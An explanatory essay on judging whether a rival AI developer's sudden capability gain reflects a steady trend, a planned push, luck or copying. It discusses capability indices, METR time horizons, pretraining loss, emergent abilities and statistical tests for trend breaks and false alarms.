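# Reading a Rival AI Developer's Sudden Capability Jump: Deliberate Plan or Accumulated Trend

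## The question an observer faces when a rival's AI suddenly improves

A capability jump is a larger gain between one artificial intelligence (AI) model and the next than observers expected for the time elapsed. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek, release new ones every few months, and outsiders start testing them immediately. These tests measure how good a model is, but a competitor or foreign government has to infer why it improved, because the explanation lies in the company's training data, unpublished code and private computing clusters.

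Nuclear rivals can count missiles and watch deployments, but AI rivals have nothing comparable to count, as Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An observer can therefore easily misjudge why a rival's AI has suddenly improved.

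### Four explanations, often mixed

An observer can explain the jump in four ways. It may reflect an accumulated trend, in which steady growth in computing power ("compute"), data and training methods would have produced the gain by that date anyway. It may come from a planned push, in which a developer or a state deliberately concentrated resources on this particular gain, for whatever purpose. It may be a chance discovery, which researchers did not foresee and could have missed. Or it may come from copying, in which the developer took the gain from someone else through theft or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

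Distillation is tempting because it is quick. In presenting MAI-Thinking-1, which it built from scratch without distillation, Microsoft AI (2026) writes that capability imitated this way comes faster but is less steerable. Microsoft was promoting its own model, so its claim about steerability is somewhat less credible. Its claim about speed is easier to believe because it runs against the company's interest.

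The explanations overlap. Every point on a trend line is a model that somebody decided to pay for. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping one well-known curve of AI progress going, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express. A gain can therefore be planned by the firm that made it and still be on trend for the field. It reflects a planned push, rather than the trend alone, if it would not have come by that date had the developer kept investing at its usual rate. Copying can also be part of a plan, and a lucky finding usually needs an expensive laboratory where somebody can notice it and try it out.

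OpenAI's experience in 2026 is an example of the mixture. That year, its models' errors in predicting text began to fall much faster than before. According to *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* in The Free Press Journal, the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing some of the research. An outsider who saw only the faster improvement might have guessed at a crash programme or a lucky find instead. Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's explanation, which any company would be glad to give.

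### Three questions that observers run together

When a rival's AI suddenly improves, an observer needs to ask whether the trend broke, whether the gain was planned, and whether the plan is hostile. Each question needs its own evidence, but people move from one to the next without noticing, assuming that a rival that leapt ahead must have meant to and must therefore mean them harm. A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a capability measure, and an observer needs results from several models, not one high score, to establish it. Planning leaves traces in budgets, hiring and the dates of decisions. Hostility depends on what the developer or its government intends to do with the result, which can't be established from test scores or budgets.

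Models from Halden, an invented developer, had gained about one point a month on a general test scale for two years. Four months after its last release, Halden brought out a model that scored ten points higher, when observers had expected four. Its next two models stayed on the higher trend line, so the score was not a fluke. Eighteen months before the jump, Halden's directors had moved half the company's compute to a new training method because customers were leaving for a cheaper competitor in the same city. They planned the gain to win those customers back and had no hostile aim. A foreign ministry that saw the scores, and later a leaked budget, would correctly conclude that the trend had broken and that the gain was planned, but it could still badly misjudge the motive.

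Conversely, a government might prepare to coerce its neighbours using models that are exactly on trend, and observers watching for jumps would see no sign of it.

### Measuring the jump

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, which now happens quickly. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because many models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch can estimate how hard each test is and give models more credit for doing well on the hard ones. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

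The frontier, meaning the best score at any date, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without reasoning training, Epoch AI found a rise of 6 points a year. If the faster trend continues, the frontier will reach about 169 in early December 2026, and Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model runs from 165 to 175. A new leader could therefore score 173 and startle observers while still being consistent with the trend. A model can also cause alarm while scoring below the trend. DeepSeek-R1 alarmed American observers in January 2025 with a score of 139.7, when the frontier line, as Epoch later fitted it, was at about 142.

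Developers can train their models towards the tests, which inflates their scores on the index. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters. If so, those developers look closer to the leaders than they are.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, instead measures a model's time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success based on how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months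 since 2019. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they are tidier than most paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows how this can make an apparent jump uncertain. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months before, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours, which would mean no advance, to 66.

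Pretraining loss is measured at an earlier stage, when a developer trains a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss is the average penalty for bad predictions on text kept out of training, and lower is better. Its exponential, called perplexity, is easier to picture. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Models with losses below 0.8 showed striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, which nobody could have predicted from the loss.

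Loss doesn't reflect what a developer adds after pretraining. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In Epoch AI's data, however, GPT-4 has an ECI score of 126 and GPT-5.2 has a score of 153. An observer who tracked only loss would have reported stagnation. Companies also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare.

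### Reading the intention

A security dilemma arises when steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe, so both may arm even though neither wants to attack. John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when rival groups have no authority above them, each gathers power to escape the power of the others, the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet threatened every country with a coast or colonies, whatever the British intended.

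Jervis also described a mistake that makes the dilemma worse. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government concludes that only an aggressor would have reason to do so. An AI developer can make the same mistake if it sees its own spending as ordinary business and its competitor's as a threat.

Bayes' rule is a way of keeping such inferences honest. In its odds form it runs:

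posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how an observer weighs two explanations before seeing a new piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are how she should weigh them afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. The two explanations have to exclude each other, so she can compare "a special push" with "no special push" but not "planned" with "on trend", since a jump may be both planned and on trend.

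Suppose an analyst starts at odds of 1 to 3 that a rival made a special push, and then the rival's AI gets a surprisingly high score. She judges that such a score would occur 60% of the time after a push and 30% of the time without one. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 3 and the probability of a push is 40%. Next she learns that the rival bought an enormous number of chips the year before. If, among developers with scores like this, 90% of those making a push buy that many chips and 80% of the rest do too, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and the probability rises only to about 43%. Evidence that fits a suspicion may barely support it if it fits the innocent explanation nearly as well.

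### Who is watching, and what they can see

Rival laboratories are the best-informed outsiders. They can try the released model, read whatever its makers publish, and compare it with their own training records, which show roughly how much capability a given amount of compute produces. But they seldom see the competitor's training records. Laboratories normally guard pretraining figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its own gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

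Governments can also use intelligence services and look for physical traces of large training runs, such as big computing sites and their electricity use. These traces show the scale of the work more clearly than its purpose. A government may also mistake a foreign company's release for a move by the foreign state. Commercial developers lead most of the advanced work, as Kreps and colleagues observe, and their timetables and incentives can differ from those of their governments.

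Investors mostly work from public charts, especially the one from METR. The Indian Express describes Wall Street investors and AI researchers poring over it for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up, or for confirmation of what they already believed.

The public sees little beyond released models. When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in the spring of 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had to use other outsiders' estimates of its ECI because Epoch had not yet published an official score. Information about unreleased models can change an observer's answer. METR later examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that, based on released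 models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models ruled that out. But the public version of METR's report left out some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions.

### What hangs on the reading

An observer who attributes a jump to the accumulated trend can be fairly patient, because other developers, including those in her own country, will probably reach the same level before long. If she attributes it to copying, she will want tighter security and perhaps sanctions. If she sees a planned push, she will be inclined to match it. And if she decides that the plan is hostile, she will begin to see sabotaging the rival's data centres as self-defence.

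In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a leader who fears a rival is close to a disarming, AI-enabled first strike may act to prevent it even if such a strike is technically impossible. Covert sabotage or a cyberattack would be hard to trace, which weakens the threat of retaliation that might otherwise deter the leader.

For Jervis, the main harms of answering a rival's build-up quickly and severely are the lost gains from cooperation and the added danger of needless arms races and wars. Where those harms would be large, a state has reason to wait for fairly unambiguous evidence, provided it could survive the delay. But patience can also fail. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War, believed Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. They followed a policy well suited to a Germany that was merely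 insecure, and it helped to destroy Europe.

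## How steady progress can look like a sudden jump

An observer has to check that a rival's progress really sped up before asking whether the rival planned the jump. Outsiders see a developer's work only when it releases a model, and they judge the model with imperfect tests. The gaps between releases and the flaws in the tests can both make steady progress look sudden.

### Irregular releases and models kept back

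If a developer's models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, close to the recent pace of the ECI frontier, a model released two months after the last one will score 2.5 points higher, and one released after eight months will score 10 points higher. Someone who compared the two gains without checking the dates would think the second was a breakthrough, although the developer never sped up.

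Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the ECI in November 2025, a little over three months after GPT-5 scored 150. That four-point gain is almost exactly what a trend of 14 points a year predicts. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini's score, so the true gain may have been less than two points or more than eight. When models come out every two months, errors of this size can easily exceed the real gain.

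Dividing each gain by the time between releases helps only if that time matches the time between finishing the models. Say the same developer finishes one model in January and the next in July. It tests the first for four months and releases it in May, but it releases the second immediately. The public sees a gain of 7.5 points in two months, three times the usual pace, although the gain took six months.

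This makes it harder to interpret Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company announced two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the difference between the two models' ECI scores into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from 12 hours to 87. The two dates don't show how long Anthropic had been working on Mythos. The 12-hour starting point was also very uncertain, and METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the day it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart.

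Developers also have models that outsiders never see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that when METR investigated Anthropic in 2026, it found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, and another from 2022. If a company withholds two models and releases the third, the public sees three ordinary steps as one large one.

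Unreleased models can also hide a real change. As thezvi notes, a lasting acceleration at Anthropic looked like a one-off jump at Mythos to anyone who saw only its public models.

Evaluators also leave gaps in the record. In May 2026, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it tells readers not to treat its chart as complete. When a model is missing from the chart, the progress made over two releases can look like a single jump.

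### Catching up

A developer that catches up with the frontier after a long gap between releases can look as if it has pulled ahead. Suppose a laboratory was five points behind the leaders and then released nothing for a year, while the frontier rose by 15. If its next model draws level with the leaders, its own score has risen by 20 points. That is a larger gain than the frontier's, but the laboratory has only caught up. To tell whether it has pulled ahead, an observer needs to compare the new model with the frontier on that date, not with the laboratory's previous model.

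Microsoft's MAI-2 is a recent example. In November 2026 Microsoft reported that its base model had a pretraining loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman explained in a statement quoted by thezvi that the figures are directly comparable because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. But OpenAI already had another model with a lower loss of about 0.76.

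Catching up can also take fewer resources than getting there first. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with less compute and 13 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta had trained it on more text that was better filtered. A rival that assumed every developer must spend as much as the leader did might wrongly suspect a secret budget or theft.

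### Tests near their limits

Scores on an ordinary benchmark rise slowly while nearly all the questions are too hard, then quickly, then slowly again once few unsolved questions remain. GPT-3 got 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 later got 86.4%. The next two models Lee lists, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, reached only 88.7% and 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Meanwhile, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, which is newer and harder, went from 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year. An observer who switched from MMLU to the new exam would have seen progress appear to stall and then surge.

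METR's estimates become less precise near the limit of its test. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. The longest tasks in its suite took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. That left too few failures to set a tight upper bound, so the confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon extended to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker, working from an estimate of about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

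Much of the public missed this uncertainty. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), the result "turned the dial from feverish to panicked" because it seemed to show the trend speeding up.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR has since extended its tests anyway. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models are also getting harder to measure.

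Uneven difficulty within a test can make a model's score jump even when the score is far from the test's maximum. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A slightly better model's time horizon may therefore jump from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold gain, but it requires far more improvement.

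Observers can trust METR's long-run trend more than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times that METR uses, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would make individual horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

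### Many small improvements, one large effect

Some jumps come from the structure of the task. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, the chance of completing it is the chance of getting a single step right, multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Success at each step | Average failed steps in 20 | Chance of completing all 20 | Task length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 12% | about 7 steps |
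| 0.97 | 0.6 | 54% | about 23 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | about 69 steps |

A developer tracking individual steps would see errors become steadily rarer, while a customer who cared only about finished work would see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding. The last column works like a time horizon. When the error rate falls to a tenth, the model can manage tasks about ten times as long.

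Real tasks don't fit this pattern exactly, because a model can sometimes notice and fix its mistakes, and some tasks are beyond it. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every step carried the same independent risk, tasks of similar length would have more similar success rates.

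Tests of multi-step reasoning nevertheless show the effect. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that, across 19 models, scores stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then rose suddenly. The researchers then used the weaker models' accuracy at each step to predict how accurate the five best models would be. The predictions worked for every intermediate step and failed only for the last one, a simple division. The weaker models probably could divide, but mistakes in earlier steps had spoiled their answers.

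### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued for years about such jumps, which they called "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ operations.

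Even experts can misread such a threshold. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected a flaw in the model's design or training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any major redesign, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. An outsider who had accepted OpenAI's diagnosis might have wrongly credited PaLM's success to an invention.

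*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. As models grow, their chance of getting each token right rises smoothly. If a test gives credit only when all *L* tokens of an answer are right, the chance of getting credit is the per-token chance raised to the power *L*, as in the 20-step example. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems by counting the wrong tokens, the same answers showed steady improvement.

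Small tests made the jumps look sharper. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. When Schaeffer and his colleagues used more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models beat chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. Those rules, exact match and multiple choice, give no partial credit.

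This is strong evidence that all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump, and that it did so in GPT-3's arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim it explains every case. Wei and colleagues had already considered the idea and found it incomplete, partly because it doesn't explain why the intermediate steps of a problem suddenly improve.

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and compared their exam scores with their pretraining loss. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the right answer, which allows partial credit. Past the threshold, though, scores rose gradually rather than in a jump.

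Later work suggests that luck in training may matter too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. As model size increased, some sets of models showed a sudden jump and others a steady rise. The chance of learning a skill may increase smoothly with size even though each model either learns it or doesn't. Training many large models this way would cost too much, so the evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained ones. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, which scoring alone can't easily explain, but this evidence also comes from small models.

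An observer with access to a rival's model can use the sceptics' method by giving partial credit, adding more questions, and checking whether the jump still appears.

### OpenAI's loss levels

In November 2026 OpenAI linked particular abilities to particular levels of pretraining loss. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could converse fluently. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use chain-of-thought reasoning well, writing out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which started producing groundbreaking results.

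Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, saying nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear where. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

Small differences in loss compound over many tokens. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.76 is a drop of 0.23 per token, or 4.6 over 20 tokens, so the better model typically gives a correct 20-token passage about e^4.6, or 100, times as much probability. This may partly explain why a small drop in loss can come with a large change in what a model can do.

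It doesn't prove that the lower loss caused the mathematical results, because, as thezvi points out, nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. OpenAI's loss also didn't fall steadily. It stayed flat for a long time before dropping quickly in 2026, so OpenAI's account combines threshold effects with a real change of pace.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the change made them 5% longer on average, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, and the chart would understate real progress. That might help explain the flat stretch, but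 it wouldn't explain the later fall if the tokens stayed the same after that.

The choice of text also matters. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code, Hindustan Times reports, and the company concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Even on suitable text, lower perplexity doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a new model is more confident, it scores better on perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Loss also can't fall below the unpredictability of the text itself. Nobody knows where that floor is, but OpenAI expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in ability.

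### When smooth progress has abrupt consequences

A sudden jump can be harmful even when the underlying trend is smooth. A proof fails if one step is wrong, and a hacker who gets through 19 of 20 defences may gain nothing. Partial credit helps researchers forecast progress, but the people affected usually care whether the whole attempt worked. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one participant endorsed the complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text.

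When steady progress starts to matter depends on what the model is used for. If failure has few consequences for the user and success is easy to recognise, a model that completes a task 12% of the time may already be dangerous, since ten independent attempts would give it about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying helps much less if the model fails for the same reason every time, as GPT-5 seemed to on many tasks. For work that has to be right the first time, even an 82% success rate may be too low. The same steady improvement could therefore alarm a country's cyber defenders long before it affected its hospitals.

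A jump in test results can also make little difference in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared charts of test results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real work was messier than the tests, and the models could handle only much shorter tasks than the charts implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

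METR's own newer tests support this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgement and is hard to score automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

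## Testing whether a trend has broken

An outsider who suspects that a rival has sped up can test this with a forecast. She chooses a measure, fits a line to the scores of models released before the suspected jump, extends it to predict the new model's score, and compares the error with the line's past errors. If the new model misses the line by no more than earlier models did, she has no good evidence of a break.

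### Making the forecast

An analyst should choose the measure and scale before she sees the new results, because almost any new model does unusually well on some test. The scale affects whether growth appears to speed up. A time horizon that doubles every four months goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, so each gain is larger than the last, but on a logarithmic scale the same growth is a straight line. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no true scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius. Whether a model was a "big leap" therefore depends partly on the measure. Changing the scale can straighten a gradual upward curve, but a sharp kink usually remains.

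Scores also change after publication. Epoch AI first gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, but its September 2026 data had 153.1. In November it moved the whole index to a new statistical model, according to its *Our latest work*. METR corrected a calculation error in its time horizons in March 2026. Its estimates also depend on debatable choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping task length at 8 hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%. An observer who mixes versions of these scores may mistake an evaluator's revision for a break in the trend.

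An analyst should leave the new model out when fitting the trend line. Otherwise the model pulls the line towards itself and looks less exceptional than it is.

Nine reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and December 2025. A straight line through their scores rises by 13.1 points a year, and the scores typically fall about 1.1 points from it. Extending that line into 2026 gives a forecast for each of the next four record-setters:

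| Model | Release date | Forecast | 90% range | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 153.7–158.8 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 157.2 | 154.6–159.9 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.0 | 156.2–161.8 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 160.7 | 157.8–163.6 | 162.5 |

The ranges widen because a small error in the slope matters more the further ahead the line is extended. All four models fall within their ranges, though GPT-5.5 Pro only barely. Three of the four beat the forecast, which is weak evidence of a slightly faster pace. But the forecasts all come from one line, so if its slope is a little too low, they will all be too low.

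These ranges are also too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in each score. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch refits its published trend to 500 resampled versions of the scores.

### What later releases can settle

A surprisingly high score has three possible explanations, and nobody can tell on release day which is right. The score may be an outlier, after which models return to the old trend line. It may be a one-off level shift, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher starting point. Or the slope may have changed, so that the gap between the models and the old line keeps growing.

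| What happened | What later models do | Later releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Return to the old line | One or two |
| Level shift | Stay above it by about the same amount | Two or three |
| Pace doubled | Move further above it each time | About three |
| Pace rose by half | The same, but more slowly | Four or five |

These rough estimates are for a first jump of 5 points, a new record every two months, and scores that scatter by about 1.5 points around the trend line. If the pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the gap from the old trend grows by only 2.3 points between releases, not much more than the scatter. After the first model and three later ones, an observer can estimate the extra slope with a standard error of about 4 points a year, small enough to recognise an extra 14. She would have to wait longer to recognise an extra 7. With a noisier measure or less frequent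 releases, she could have to wait years.

The later models also have to be comparable to the flagship that beat the trend. Companies sell models in several sizes, and a cheaper one can fall on the old trend line even if the flagship's jump was real.

### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a version of this test to the whole industry. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools.

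They fitted eight curves to each measure, where *y* is the score and *t* is the time in years since the first model in the data:

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a + bt* | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | A jump and a new pace for reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a single break | A change of pace at a date chosen from the data |
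| Log-augmented line | *a + t(b + c* ln *t)* | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a + bt + ct²* | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ*, with *p* > 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a + beᶜᵗ* | Gains that grow by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *a + b/(t₀ − t)* | An infinite score at time *t₀* |

A curve that can bend will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even when the bend is only noise. Epoch therefore judged the curves on their forecasts, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next model to the training data, refitted the curves, and predicted again, repeating this for each model in turn.

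They chose in advance to rank the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Six months was long enough to be a real forecast, but short enough for the few years of data available. For each curve they squared the errors, averaged them and took the square root. This root mean square penalises large misses more than a plain average does. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 points have a root mean square of 2.4, compared with an average of 2.

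The researchers also checked whether the result depended on how they prepared the data. They repeated the analysis with only record-setting models, and then with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also used the best score available on each day, with and without gradually filling in the gaps between records. Filling the gaps keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time. Finally, they removed observations to see whether another curve would then fit better.

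Epoch found that progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, but not on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line did best. Across the three measures that accelerated, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep.

The WeirdML result may mean that the speed-up is narrower than the other three measures suggest. Those measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. This lets developers use reinforcement learning, which has a model practise on problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. WeirdML's restrictions have not been a focus of that training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a real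 break.

Epoch could not determine the exact shape of the acceleration, because several upward-bending curves also forecast well on individual measures. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that progress sped up on these tests without knowing whether it has settled at a new pace or is still accelerating.

The date of the break is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the ECI's break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the break in METR's time horizon in October 2024. An observer looking for the decision that caused the break would have to search a period of at least six months, in which a large company makes many decisions that might look like the cause.

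Confirmation of the faster pace was slow. METR had raised the possibility in March 2025, but the estimate rested on only six models. Epoch's study appeared in April 2026, 19 months after the first reasoning models.

### False alarms

A 90% prediction interval leaves 5% of on-trend scores above its upper edge. That may be an acceptable risk for one test, but governments and investors watch many developers. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year and all of them stay on trend. An observer who raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the upper edge runs 30 tests a year and should expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

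Now suppose one of the 30 releases is a real break, and her test catches 80% of real breaks. In an average year she gets 0.8 correct alarms and 1.45 false ones, so only 36% of her alarms are correct. She would be wrong to take the 5% threshold to mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be a real break.

She could set a stricter threshold, but she would then miss many real breaks. To keep the yearly chance of any false alarm at 5%, she would need a threshold of about 0.17% for each model. If scores are normally distributed around the trend line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, she would have to ignore any score less than 4.4 points above the line, instead of 2.5.

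Waiting for confirmation usually works better. If she also requires the developer's next model to pass the 5% test, false alarms fall from 1.45 a year to about 0.07. Even if she again catches only 80% of real breaks, about 90% of her confirmed alarms will be correct. These figures assume that the two errors are independent. A developer that trains its models towards the tests may score above the trend line every time, so she should also confirm the jump on different tests.

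Watching more measures creates more false alarms. If an analyst tests 30 releases a year on four measures each, she runs 120 tests and, at a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect six false alarms. People who hear only about the surprising results won't know how many unsurprising ones there were.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 61 days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It measured the model on its own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks. Todd found that Mythos looked like about six months of progress in two months on that index.

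Anthropic estimated the change of pace by fitting two joined lines. The later line was 1.86 times as steep as the earlier one with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as steep with the break one release later, at Opus 4.6. Both estimates depended heavily on Mythos, and one model isn't enough to establish a slope.

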